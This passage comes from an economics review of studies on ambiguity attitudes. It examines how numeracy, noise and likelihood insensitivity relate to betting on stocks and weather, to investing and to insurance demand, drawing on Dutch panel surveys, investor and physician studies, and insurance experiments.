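A score of 0.63 is at about the 67th percentile of the sample, and −0.72 is at the 22nd. The least numerate group therefore stands out for its erratic answers rather than for the flattest response to likelihood. The ambiguity-averse and ambiguity-seeking groups both respond less to likelihood, although both are more numerate. This is a problem for the idea that low numeracy works mainly by flattening a steady response, because the least numerate group should then have the highest insensitivity.

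The other three groups, the 80% of people who answered fairly consistently, fit the numeracy explanation better. Their random errors are about the same size, and their insensitivity to likelihood rises from 0.28 to 0.64 to 0.71 as the numeracy score falls from 0.63 to 0.05 to −0.20.

The most and least numerate groups are easy to confuse from choice counts alone. If people could either bet on an event they think is 25% likely or take a known 25% chance, the near-neutral group would choose the event 70% of the time and the noisy group 60%. If both probabilities were 75%, they would choose the event 31% and 30% of the time. The groups differ much more in set-monotonicity violations, which the noisy group committed in 25% of comparisons, about twice as often as the others.

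### How flat is the noisy group's response?

The figure of 0.47 for the noisy group depends heavily on the statistical model. Von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) repeated the analysis with the plain index *a* in *Online Appendix Accompanying The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*. About 80% of people stayed in the same group, but the noisy group now had the highest insensitivity, at 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the averse group, 0.85 for the seeking group and 0.46 for the near-neutral group. An *a* of 1.00 means that the noisy group, on average, valued a bet on two of the three outcomes no more than a bet on one.

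Both numbers are imperfect measures of how these people treat unknown odds. The plain index is too high if they guess, because guessing pulls answers toward 50%. The model's estimate is probably too low. Someone who ignores the events and gives answers that scatter around 50% might value "more than €1,100" at 80% in one wave and 20% in the next. Because the model lets beliefs change between waves, it can treat part of this scatter as a change of mind about the stock market. To do so, it has to assume that the person responds to their own beliefs, which lowers their estimated insensitivity.

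The model assumes that the noisy group's errors average zero. If so, they would nearly cancel out over more than 400 people and several waves, and the plain index would be about right. The two main explanations for the group average of 1.00 are therefore that these people's errors pull their answers toward the middle, as guessing does, or that these people hardly respond to likelihood.

The researchers do have evidence for their model. At the end of a wave, participants who had not yet seen the question that would count for payment answered it, which gave the researchers 6,070 extra choices to predict. The model's predictions had an average squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.114 for the plain index and 0.25 for a coin toss. The model's advantage over the plain index came mainly from people whose plain index was above 1, so it may show only that ruling out impossible estimates improves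 predictions.

### How strong the link with numeracy is

The researchers also related each person's estimates to numeracy, controlling for age, gender, education, income, wealth and risk aversion. For each standard deviation of higher numeracy, insensitivity was 0.05 lower in the model and 0.09 lower with the plain index. The two methods probably err in opposite directions for people whose responses are noisy, so the true figure may well lie between them. Average insensitivity was 0.52 in the model and 0.80 with the plain index, so most of it would remain even if numeracy rose by two standard deviations.

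Errors in the numeracy score would make the link between numeracy and insensitivity look weaker than it is, but the link would have to be many times stronger to explain the differences between the groups. The near-neutral and averse groups differ by 0.83 standard deviations in numeracy, which corresponds to a difference in insensitivity of about 0.04 in the model. The actual difference is 0.43, partly because the algorithm used insensitivity to sort people into groups.

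Random errors were 3.4 percentage points smaller, on average, for each extra standard deviation of numeracy. Relative to how much people vary on each measure, this link is about twice as strong as numeracy's link with insensitivity and almost five times as strong as its link with aversion. The noisy group was also the oldest, with an average age of 65, but the link between numeracy and errors remains after adjusting for age.

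If researchers in other surveys use the plain index and find that less numerate people are more insensitive, part of that difference arises because less numerate people answer more erratically. In the Dutch data, the link between numeracy and insensitivity is almost twice as large when noise is left in the index.

### What the numeracy score contains

The researchers relate ambiguity attitudes only to a combined numeracy score, so they cannot say whether skill with probabilities predicts insensitivity better than the other skills in the score. The score averages three tests with equal weight. The basic test asks, for example, what a €300 sofa costs in a half-price sale. The financial test is about interest and inflation. The probability test has seven questions, five of them from Hudomiet and colleagues. One gives a 50% chance of rain at home and an unrelated 50% chance of rain in New York,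 and asks for the chance of rain in both places (25%).

The financial questions are a particular problem because the bets were about shares. People who follow the stock market probably know more about interest and inflation and have a better idea of how far the index moves in six months. The numeracy score could then predict their bets because it partly reflects market knowledge, even if probability skill had no effect.

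The researchers wrote the last two probability questions themselves because they relate to set-monotonicity. If there is a 50% chance that tomorrow will be at least 10°C, the chance that it will be at least 15°C must be lower than 50%. Someone who doesn't see this is likely to value a bet on a narrower event more than a bet on a wider one. These questions make up only about a tenth of the combined score, but they partly test the same mistake that the researchers count as noise in the bets.

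Carelessness could also link numeracy to noise. A person who rushes through a survey will do badly on arithmetic questions and answer the betting questions erratically, whatever their ability. The researchers excluded waves in which people answered quickly and chose the same option every time, but these were only 2% of the total.

### Insensitivity over time and across subjects

People bet on the stock index six times, so the researchers could check whether insensitivity lasts. They used estimates from the first three waves to predict those from the last three, combining pairs of early waves to correct for measurement error. They made a similar correction when comparing bets on the stock market with bets on winter temperatures. A coefficient of 1 means that a difference between two people carries over completely, either to the later waves or to the other kind of bet.

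| Measure | Early to late waves, uncorrected | Early to late waves, corrected | Stock market to weather, uncorrected | Stock market to weather, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insensitivity | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Aversion | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Size of random errors | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

After correction, all three measures are almost perfectly stable over time. Two people who differ by 0.20 in lasting insensitivity to stock market events still differ, on average, by about 0.19 a year and a half later. A lasting attitude could explain this stability, but so could numeracy, which is also stable in adults, or a habit of guessing, which the correction would count as a lasting trait.

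The comparison with weather bets is more useful. Aversion carries over fully, but only about 60% of a difference in insensitivity does. On the simplest interpretation, 60% of the lasting variation in people's insensitivity to stock market events comes from something that also affects their weather bets, and 40% is specific to the stock market. General skill with probabilities can explain only the shared part, because a person has the same skill in both sets of bets. Other traits that affect both, including a general attitude toward the unknown, could also explain some of that part.

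The part of insensitivity specific to the stock market could reflect how vague a person finds share prices. It could also reflect financial knowledge, which helps with shares but not with the weather. Among people with the same insensitivity to stock market events, those who said they understood climate change well were not clearly less insensitive to temperatures. Numeracy did not help to predict insensitivity to temperatures either, after accounting for the stock market bets. This is consistent with numeracy acting through the part of insensitivity common to both kinds of bet.

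The Covid-19 crisis provided an unplanned test of whether vagueness raises insensitivity, because the May 2020 wave came shortly after extreme swings in share prices. Insensitivity was about 0.03 higher than in the first wave and fell again by the next. The direction fits the vagueness explanation, but the change is much smaller than in Henkel's weather experiment, where a more distant date raised *a* by 0.16 to 0.20. Average insensitivity did not fall as people gained experience with the bets, although their random errors became slightly smaller.

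### Dutch investors and four assets

Anantanasuwong and colleagues surveyed a different Dutch panel and based their main results on 295 people who owned financial assets. These investors bet on the price of a familiar company's shares, the Amsterdam stock index, a world stock index and Bitcoin, for a prize of €15.

The results of Anantanasuwong and colleagues agree with the panel study on the difference between aversion and insensitivity. Aversion to one asset correlated at 0.62 to 0.74 with aversion to another, and a single factor accounted for 77% of the variation. For insensitivity, which they interpret as perceived ambiguity, the correlations were only 0.35 to 0.55. Average insensitivity was 0.64 for the familiar share and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other three assets. The same investor can therefore find a well-known company fairly predictable and Bitcoin almost completely unpredictable.

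Investors with more education and better financial literacy perceived less ambiguity. Investors averaged 10.6 out of 12 on the literacy test, so it could not distinguish well between them. This may be one reason all the measured characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation in perceived ambiguity. Age, education, income and similar traits accounted for most of that, and literacy and attitudes to known risks added only four percentage points.

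Another reason may be that the researchers dropped every value of *a* below 0 or above 1 from this analysis. Values above 1 come from people who violated set-monotonicity, and in the Dutch panel the least numerate people did so most often. Dropping these values may have removed many of the people in whom low numeracy would matter most. Keeping them also has a drawback, because the correlation between a person's insensitivity to different assets was only 0.16 with all values included, compared with 0.45 in the screened data.

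Investors who were more averse to known risks also tended to be more averse to ambiguous ones, but ambiguity aversion was not related to financial literacy. The researchers measured both attitudes with choice lists in the same session, so a habit of picking the safer-looking option, whether from taste or inattention, would raise both scores. Other surveys do not consistently find this link. Von Gaudecker and colleagues count two earlier studies in which more risk-averse people were less averse to ambiguity and two, including the investor study, in which they were more averse. In their own data, the relation is zero after adjusting for other traits.

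### Surveys with urns

The earlier surveys used Ellsberg's urns. In January 2010, members of the Dutch LISS panel, which von Gaudecker and colleagues later used, played three betting games with known and unknown odds. According to the panel's *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice*, 1,933 of the 2,491 people who received the questionnaire completed it. Dimmock and colleagues studied urn bets in this panel and found an average *a* between 0.35 and 0.40. In the later waves, the plain index averaged 0.80 for the stock market.

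The two surveys differed in their questions and respondents, among other things, so the comparison is only rough. But Dutch adults' numeracy cannot have fallen enough in a decade to double their insensitivity. A more likely explanation is that share prices are harder to judge than urns. People can use the symmetry between an urn's colours to estimate the probability of each, but they have no such starting point for the stock market.

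von Gaudecker and colleagues describe their finding that insensitivity falls with education and numeracy as in line with Dimmock and colleagues' Dutch results and with those for investors. The American urn survey remains an exception, since college graduates there were *more* insensitive.

Neither of the two urn surveys nor the investor study found a significant link between financial numeracy and ambiguity aversion. The Dutch panel study found a small one. Each extra standard deviation of numeracy was associated with a *b* 0.02 lower, on a scale from −1 to 1.

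These results don't really conflict. A survey of about 1,900 people who varied as much in aversion as those in the Dutch urn survey would detect a link of 0.02 only about half the time, and one of 295 investors would almost always miss it. But the urn survey would almost certainly have detected a link twice as large. The null results are therefore good evidence that any link between numeracy and aversion is small, but only weak evidence that there is none.

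A 2018 study by l'Haridon and coauthors also used urns, with students from 30 countries. Anantanasuwong and colleagues report that personal characteristics explained at most 3% of the variation in ambiguity aversion in such urn studies, and that l'Haridon and coauthors attributed the unexplained part to noise. In the investor study, characteristics explained 23%, mostly through risk attitudes and financial literacy. The student data are a poor test of numeracy's role, because university students have similar amounts of schooling and erratic answers make weak relationships hard to detect.

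### Physicians in April 2020

*Are physicians rational under ambiguity?* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 127 American physicians, who are professionally trained to judge uncertain evidence, with 130 other Americans, all recruited online in April 2020. Participants could win $10 by betting on the Dow Jones share index and on the daily number of new Covid-19 cases in the United States, which almost nobody could forecast at the time.

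| Average *a* | Dow Jones index | New Covid-19 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Other participants | 1.05 | 0.86 |

Physicians' insensitivity was 0.24 lower than other participants' when they bet on share prices. When they bet on Covid-19, the gap was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero. Ambiguity aversion did not clearly differ between the groups for either type of bet. Gao and colleagues conclude that physicians handled the new disease no more rationally than the public did.

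If medical training improved general skill with probabilities, and this skill reduced insensitivity, physicians should have done better on both subjects. The results seem to contradict this, but only weakly. The margin of error on the Covid-19 gap is about ±0.17, so the true gap could be as large as the one for share prices, and the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant.

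Medical expertise may also have mattered less than interest in financial markets. About 79% of the physicians had investment experience, compared with 39% of the others. But investment experience was not associated with lower insensitivity in this sample, and the physicians' advantage with share prices remained after the researchers adjusted for experience, income and education.

Education is difficult to adjust for because 83% of the physicians had a doctorate, compared with only 6% of the others (about eight people). This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that people with graduate degrees were much less averse to ambiguity but no less insensitive. In the Dutch surveys, education was associated mainly with lower insensitivity.

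Gao and colleagues did not test numeracy, and noise in the answers may have contributed to the high averages. No stable attitude in these models can produce the non-physicians' average *a* of 1.05. The researchers repeated one question per subject and found no change in the average answer, but random guessing would also leave the average unchanged. If the non-physicians guessed more often than the physicians, their *a* would be higher even if both groups felt the same way about the stock market.

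### Links with real investments

If the measures from these small bets are valid, they should predict what people do with their own money. In theory, a flat response to likelihood can discourage people from buying shares. For example, the Amsterdam index rose in 63% of the half-year periods between 1999 and 2019. Someone who knows this but has an *a* of 0.60 and no ambiguity aversion would value a bet on a rise the same as a bet with a known 55% chance of winning.

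About a fifth of the Dutch panel owned risky assets such as shares, funds or bonds. Ownership was 31% in the near-neutral group, 21% in the seeking group, 13% in the noisy group and 8% in the averse group. Much of this difference reflects other traits, since the near-neutral group was also the richest and best educated. After adjusting for wealth, income, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other traits, von Gaudecker and colleagues found that the averse group was 8 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral group to own risky assets. The noisy group was 5 points less likely, a marginally significant difference, and the seeking group was 2 points less likely, which could be due to chance. Results were similar in data from tax records.

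The ambiguity-seeking group was more than twice as insensitive as the near-neutral group, yet after these adjustments it was about as likely to invest. This suggests that insensitivity alone does not keep many people out of the market. In an analysis using each person's own estimates instead of the groups, people one standard deviation more insensitive were 2.2 percentage points less likely to own risky assets, and people one standard deviation more ambiguity-averse were 2.9 points less likely. The size of people's random errors made no clear difference.

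Dimmock and colleagues found a similar figure in the urn survey. Insensitivity was associated with a 2.8-percentage-point lower chance of owning shares or funds, but this was only marginally significant with all adjustments. Ambiguity aversion mattered only among people who felt they knew little about the stock market.

The evidence from the 295 investors is weaker. Those who perceived less ambiguity about an asset were more likely to own it, but the link shrank once the researchers adjusted for education and financial literacy. About 30% owned the company share they had named, but only 2.4% (about seven people) owned cryptocurrencies and 1.4% (about four) owned a fund that tracked the world index, so any conclusion about Bitcoin depends on a handful of investors. The comparison with 230 people who owned no financial assets is more reliable. These non-investors were more insensitive than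 the investors but no more averse to ambiguity.

Buying an asset may also make people less averse to ambiguity about it, as Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ambiguity Attitudes about Investments*, an earlier version of the study. Researchers have often used urns for this reason, since owning shares is unlikely to change how someone feels about bets on coloured balls. Bets on real assets are closer to actual investment decisions, but they make it harder to tell whether attitudes affect investing or investing affects attitudes.

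### Numeracy, education or familiarity

In these surveys, people who respond most strongly to likelihood tend to be numerate, educated, well off and familiar with financial markets. Each of these traits could reduce insensitivity, but their effects are hard to separate because the traits occur together. In the Dutch panel, people with higher education scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on numeracy than people with the least education, after adjusting for wealth and other traits. The quarter of the sample with the most financial assets scored 0.80 higher than the quarter with the least.

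Statistical adjustment cannot fully separate traits such as education and numeracy when they are measured imperfectly. If only skill with probabilities affects insensitivity, and a short test measures that skill roughly, education will also seem to matter because educated people have more of the skill that the test missed. Conversely, if schooling reduces insensitivity in ways unrelated to numbers, three broad categories of education will not capture all of its effect, and the estimated effect of numeracy will include some of the rest. In the Dutch panel, higher education and an extra standard deviation of numeracy were each associated with about 0.05 less insensitivity, and either process could have produced this result.

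Familiarity has the same problem. Only 55% of the investors could name a company share they knew, and the others answered questions about the electronics company Philips. Those who named a share perceived 0.18 less ambiguity about it. Knowing a company may make its share price seem less vague. But people who follow companies may also be better with numbers, and they may have picked shares they found predictable.

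Repeated measurement does not solve the problem either. Von Gaudecker and colleagues gave each numeracy test twice, about two years apart, and averaged the scores. Comparing people whose scores rose to those whose scores fell would remove fixed differences such as schooling. But adults' numeracy probably changes little in two years, so most of the change in a person's score would be measurement error.

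## Insurance choices and what a decision model must include

The Dutch bets on share prices resemble investing, but a family living beside a river has to decide what protection against a possible loss is worth. Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2025), in *Attitudes Toward Uncertain Risks*, studied that decision in a representative sample of US households. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2021), *Uncertainty and the Demand for Insurance*.

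### Insuring a machine

About 4,400 adults from an online panel each "owned" a machine that paid 100 virtual dollars, worth $5 in real money, unless it broke. In five of their ten decisions, they knew the exact chance of damage, which was between 2% and 90%. In the other five, they saw a range around the chance, for example 8% to 32% instead of 20%. Half of the participants learned that every number in the range was equally likely, which makes the risk a compound lottery. The other half saw only the range, which makes the risk ambiguous.

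For each machine, people stated the most they would pay for full insurance. The computer then drew a price between 0 and 100. They bought the insurance at that price if it was no higher than their maximum, so they had no reason to misstate their maximum. The table shows average answers in one of the four groups, which had about 1,060 members.

| Exact chance of damage | Range shown instead | Price when the chance was exact | Extra paid when only the range was given |
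|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1–3% | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 6–14% | 31.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 8–32% | 36.6 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 38–42% | 49.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 83–97% | 77.9 | −1.1 |

When people knew the chance of a loss, the price they paid for insurance rose by only 50 between a 2% risk and a 90% risk, while the expected loss rose by 88. They were strongly risk-averse at 2%, paying 14 times the expected loss, but risk-loving at 90%, paying less than the expected loss. Across the whole sample, people switched from risk-averse to risk-loving at a risk of about 60%.

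People also paid more when the risk was uncertain, mostly when damage was unlikely. Knowing that the numbers in the range were equally likely made little difference. The ranges flattened this group's response only slightly. Between the lowest and highest chances of damage, the price rose by 46 instead of 50. That is about 7% less, far below the values of *a* in the weather experiment, but no range was wider than 24 points.

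The extra payment is hard to explain by the odds alone. Judging from the group's other prices, they would have paid about 28.6 to insure against a known 3% risk. They paid 30.7 when the risk was between 1% and 3%, even though 3% was the worst case. Some of them may have paid extra to avoid an uncomfortable question.

The order of the questions affected prices about as much as the uncertainty did. Prices were a little over two virtual dollars lower for whichever set of five questions came second. Averaging over both orders removes this effect and leaves an extra payment of about 2.2 virtual dollars for the uncertainty.

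People who paid more above the expected loss to insure against exact risks paid less extra for uncertain ones, with a correlation between −0.24 and −0.35 at every chance of loss. Error alone could produce this correlation. The extra payment is the price for the uncertain risk minus the price for the exact one, so someone who enters too high a price for the exact risk will look both more risk-averse and less averse to uncertainty. Gandhi and colleagues corrected for this by estimating each premium a second time from the same person's answers at neighbouring chances, and the correlation remained at about −0.3.

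The correction does not address people who give much the same answer to everything. Someone who offers 70 to insure every machine looks very risk-averse when damage is unlikely and offers nothing extra for uncertainty. The fifth of participants whose prices responded least to the chance of damage accounted for most of the negative link between risk aversion and the extra payment for uncertainty.

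### Why the model needs probability weighting

In expected utility theory, the price *W* that a person will pay to avoid losing the whole amount, here set to 1, satisfies

u(*w* − *W*) = *p* × u(*w* − 1) + (1 − *p*) × u(*w*)

where *w* is the person's wealth, u is utility and *p* is the chance of the loss. If utility bends downward throughout, *W* is above *p* for every chance. If it bends upward throughout, *W* is below *p* for every chance. To fit the survey, utility would have to be above a straight line for losses of up to about $3 and below it for losses between $3 and $5. Measuring gains and losses from a reference point does not remove the problem.

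The set-of-probabilities and smooth models reduce to expected utility when the odds are known, so they fail for the same reason it does. Probability weighting fits the prices easily. If utility is proportional to money, the price equals the weight, so this group gave a 2% chance a weight of 28% and a 90% chance a weight of 78%.

The argument shows only that a model needs something that flattens responses to *known* chances. Leaning toward a default answer, as in the cognitive-noise account, would flatten them too. A researcher could also keep the set-of-probabilities model for ambiguity and add a weighting function for known chances.

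Evidence from real insurance also counts against plain expected utility. Collier, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Small and Large Stakes*, examined the flood insurance of more than 100,000 households. Over 94% chose one of the two lowest of six deductibles (the amount a household pays before the insurer contributes). Explaining these choices with expected utility requires a median relative risk aversion of 108, while economists usually assume single digits. *Willingness to Pay for Insurance in Denmark* estimated that households would pay only slightly more than the fair price under expected utility, but significantly more once the model included probability weighting.

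### Weighting at both stages

Gandhi and colleagues extend Segal's two-stage model by giving each stage its own weighting function. For the machine with an 8% to 32% chance of damage, the weights for known risks determine what insurance is worth at each chance in the range, and the first-stage weights apply to how likely each of those chances is. For a narrow range, the extra payment is approximately

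extra payment = *h* × *s* × (2*A* − 1)

where *h* is half the width of the range, *s* is the slope of the weighting function for known risks, and *A* is the average first-stage weight, which is 0.5 for someone who does not distort. A person whose price hardly changes with the chance of damage has a small *s*, so a range makes little difference to them. This is how the model produces the negative correlation, since people with flat weights also overpay most for unlikely losses.

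A rough calculation suggests that the model predicts the extra payment poorly. In a simple regression, the slope averaged 0.61 and *A* averaged 0.52. For the 8% to 32% range, the formula then gives 12 × 0.61 × 0.04, or about 0.3, whereas people paid 4.6 extra. People differed widely around these averages, so the two figures need not match exactly. But the formula also implies that the extra payment grows in proportion to the range, and making the range 12 times as wide raised the payment only from 2.5 to 4.6.

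For the full estimates, the researchers gave both weighting functions a standard form:

weight = exp(−β × (−ln *p*)^α)

When α is below 1, people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. It was below 1 for 93% of people for known risks, and for practically everyone at the first stage. For known risks, the most common values were 0.86 for α and 0.92 for β, though people differed widely. These values are close to accurate, turning 10% into 15% and 90% into 88%. At the first stage, nearly everyone was close to 0.44 and 0.80, which turn 10% into 32% and 90% into 74%. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that people's attitudes to uncertainty are much more alike than their attitudes to known risks.

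That conclusion may result largely from the statistical method. The 2021 model assumes that the values for both stages come from one population distribution, whose typical values are also 0.44 and 0.80. Such a model pulls a person's estimates toward the typical values when that person's answers provide little information. Only five answers per person contained any information about the first stage, so the apparent similarity may mostly mean that the survey provided too little information to distinguish people.

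### Skill and the price of uncertainty

The survey ended with a question that paid $1 for correctly reducing a range of chances to a single chance. About 59% of the people compared in the working paper got it right, and they paid much less to insure against known risks than those who got it wrong. They paid 22.6 rather than 34.2 for a 5% risk, and 30.6 rather than 42.4 for a 20% risk.

The extra payment for uncertainty did not follow this pattern. When the range was 3% to 7%, it was 2.7 in both groups. When the range was 8% to 32%, it was 5.2 among people who answered correctly and 3.9 among the rest. Similarly, people with above-median scores for financial literacy or cognitive ability weighted known risks more accurately but did not clearly pay less for uncertainty. In *On Information and the Demand for Insurance*, Gandhi, Samek and Serrano-Padial (2020) report that personal characteristics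 of this kind accounted for about 20% of the variation in what people paid above the fair price for known risks, and about 1% of the variation in the extra payment for uncertainty.

Skill mattered more when finding an uncertain risk required a calculation. In a companion experiment with 119 students in Wisconsin, some machines failed only if two events both happened. If the chances were 40% and 25%, for example, students had to multiply them to find the overall risk of 10%. For these machines, each additional point on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers was associated with an extra payment about three points lower. Test scores made no clear difference when the risk was given as a range, whose midpoint is easy to see.

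### Very small chances and unreliable insurers

Averages can hide opposite responses to rare losses. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012) ran an insurance experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, some exact and some ambiguous. Many people would pay nothing in either case, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people paid nothing and the others paid more. Worry predicted the amounts much better than people's own probability estimates did. This fits the finding that Americans paid more to insure against a 1% to 3% chance of loss than insurance against a 3% chance was worth to them. A single weighting curve fitted to the average would describe neither the people who ignored the risk nor those who overpaid.

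Uncertainty can also reduce demand for insurance when it concerns whether the insurer will pay. Biener, Landmann and Santana, in *Contract Nonperformance Risk and Uncertainty in Insurance Markets*, studied policies that might fail to pay a valid claim. Introducing a risk of non-payment reduced demand by 17.1 percentage points, and introducing uncertainty reduced it by 14.5 points. People who were averse to risk and ambiguity reacted most. A model must therefore specify which probability is ambiguous to predict whether ambiguity increases demand.

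### Chances in words

Households often hear about risks in words rather than numbers. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) asked 200 people in the UK to value lottery tickets that paid 200 pence or nothing. A random 51 saw the chance of winning as a number, and the other 149 saw it as one of the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses. Each person stated the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

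| Phrase | Number | Average price with the number (pence) | Average price with the phrase (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 1% | 75 | 76 |
| Unlikely | 25% | 98 | 89 |
| About as likely as not | 50% | 120 | 109 |
| Likely | 75% | 154 | 140 |
| Virtually certain | 99% | 173 | 163 |

When the chances were given as numbers, ticket prices rose about half as much as the tickets' expected value, so most of the flatness in the response was there without any vagueness. Giving the chances as phrases made the response about 11% flatter and lowered the prices of tickets that were likely to win.

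People may understand "likely" differently from 75%, so Bodenberger and Thommes also asked participants to translate the words into numbers and compared people of similar age and gender whose translations were close to the intended number. "Likely" still reduced the price by 23 pence and "about as likely as not" by 14 pence. The other three differences were not statistically significant and did not grow steadily with likelihood. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a dislike of vague words than of extra insensitivity to likelihood.

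Numeracy affected how people responded to low probabilities. It was measured with the Berlin Numeracy Test, a short test of reasoning about chances. For a ticket with a 1% chance, people in the top quarter of scores asked 39 pence less than those in the bottom quarter, and people in the second-highest quarter asked 62 pence less. Numeracy made no clear difference at chances of 50% and above. The analysis pools chances described in words with those given as numbers, so it can't show whether numerate people cope better with vagueness or just with small chances.

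The prices suggest some confusion, since people asked for 75 pence for a 1% chance of 200 pence, which has an expected value of 2 pence. The urn on the screen also held only ten tickets, so it could not show a 1% or a 75% chance.

### Whether insensitivity belongs to the person or the source

Gandhi and colleagues treat both weighting functions as properties of the person. Their survey could not test this, because the same computer determined what happened to every machine. They suggest applying the model to real insurance data by comparing what a person pays for, for example, car and home insurance, and using the volatility of claims in each market to measure vagueness. This comparison assumes that the person weights car accidents and burst pipes in the same way, except for differences in vagueness.

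The Dutch panel casts doubt on this assumption, because aversion carried over fully from shares to the weather but insensitivity only partly. A reasonable model therefore gives each person a general level of insensitivity and adjusts it for each source, while keeping aversion mostly constant across sources. The source theory of Baillon and colleagues allows such adjustments and needs no two-stage lotteries.

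### Two households with the same index

Suppose two families, the Larsens and the Brandts, live beside the same river. A researcher finds from their bets on next spring's water level that both have an *a* of 0.40 and a *b* of zero. Both families put the chance of a flood at 10%, a flood would cost each of them €1,000, and both treat known chances accurately.

The Larsens answer carefully, but the forecast is vague. They consider every chance of a flood from 6% to 46% and use the middle value, 26%, so they would always pay up to €260 for insurance. The Brandts trust their 10% forecast and would pay up to €100 when they work out the answer. But 40% of the time they can't work it out and name a random amount between €0 and €1,000, so their average answer is also €260.

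An insurer now offers a policy for €200. The Larsens always buy it. The Brandts buy it only if they get lost and name more than €200, which happens 32% of the time.

| | Larsens: *a* | Larsens: chance of buying | Brandts: *a* | Brandts: chance of buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.40 | 100% | 0.40 | 32% |
| After a better forecast | 0.20 | 0% | 0.40 | 32% |
| After help with arithmetic | 0.40 | 100% | 0.10 | 8% |

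The better forecast halves the Larsens' uncertainty without changing their best guess. Their range is now 8% to 28%, so they value the policy at €180 and turn it down. The forecast has no effect on the Brandts, who already had a definite probability, unless it also makes the question easier to answer. With arithmetic help, such as a worksheet that adds up the chances, the Brandts guess 10% of the time instead of 40%, and their average valuation falls to €140. This help has no effect on the Larsens, who were already doing the sums correctly.

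Asking both families the same question twice would tell them apart before anyone spends money on either kind of help.

### Adding an error term

A model without an error term would give both families the same weighting curve and wrongly predict that a better forecast would change what the Brandts do. An error term that is the same for everyone does not solve the problem. Gandhi and colleagues used one because they had only ten answers per person. In their estimates, when the predicted price is 50, half of the actual answers fall between about 42 and 58, and about 7% of all answers are exactly 0 or 100. The answers of a family as erratic as the Brandts would vary more than this, and much of the excess would appear in the estimates as distorted weights.

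The alternative is to estimate a separate error for each person. *Risk Preferences in the Small for a Large Population* (von Gaudecker, van Soest and Wengström, 2008) does this for 1,422 Dutch respondents, estimating each one's tendency to choose at random. The model covers known risks, but the same method would identify the Brandts. The method needs many answers per person, or repeated questions.

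The form of the error also matters. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) shows that if the amount of noise depends on which options are on offer, a person with more risk-averse preferences can choose the risky option more often than someone less risk-averse. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) instead adds the noise to the amount of money a person finds as good as the option, and allows the noise to differ between choosing and stating a price.

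Valuation errors can mislead researchers even when they average zero. Suppose an option is worth €10 to someone, but they overvalue it by €1 nine times out of ten and undervalue it by €9 the remaining time. Their stated prices correctly average €10. But if they choose between the option and €10.50, they will take the option 90% of the time, even though €10.50 is worth more to them. A researcher who estimates insensitivity from choice lists and applies it to stated insurance prices could therefore mistake a difference in noise for a difference in attitude.

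### Where numeracy belongs

Numeracy could enter the model through the weights, the error or the perceived range. The US survey supports letting it affect the weights for *known* chances, since people who failed the compound-lottery question paid about 10 to 12 points more to insure against exact low risks. The survey gives little reason to let numeracy affect the extra weighting of uncertain risks. The first-stage estimates are too imprecise to settle this, but the prices people stated also support leaving numeracy out of that extra weighting.

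In the Dutch panel, low numeracy scores went mainly with erratic answers, which supports letting numeracy affect the model's error term. By that reasoning, the Brandts are the less numerate family in the example. A model that omits this effect will attribute their guesses to a distorted view of the river's risk.

Whether numeracy affects the perceived range depends on how people get their information. The US survey gave everyone the range, so numeracy could not narrow it. The Larsens may have had to estimate theirs from 40 years of water levels. If they can't turn those records into a frequency, their forecast is vague partly because their numeracy is low, and a worked calculation would narrow their range just as a better forecast would. To include this effect, researchers have to ask people for their ranges, as Henkel did, and test their numeracy in the same survey.

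Insurance demand also depends on people's beliefs about the odds, which these experiments hold fixed by stating them. A family that thinks a 10% flood risk is 2% will underinsure even if it weights probabilities accurately and answers consistently. Baillon, Kraft and colleagues asked Filipino households what they would pay for health insurance and what medical costs they expected. They split the difference between what households would pay and the fair price into parts due to misjudged risk, the curvature of utility and probability weighting, plus a residual.
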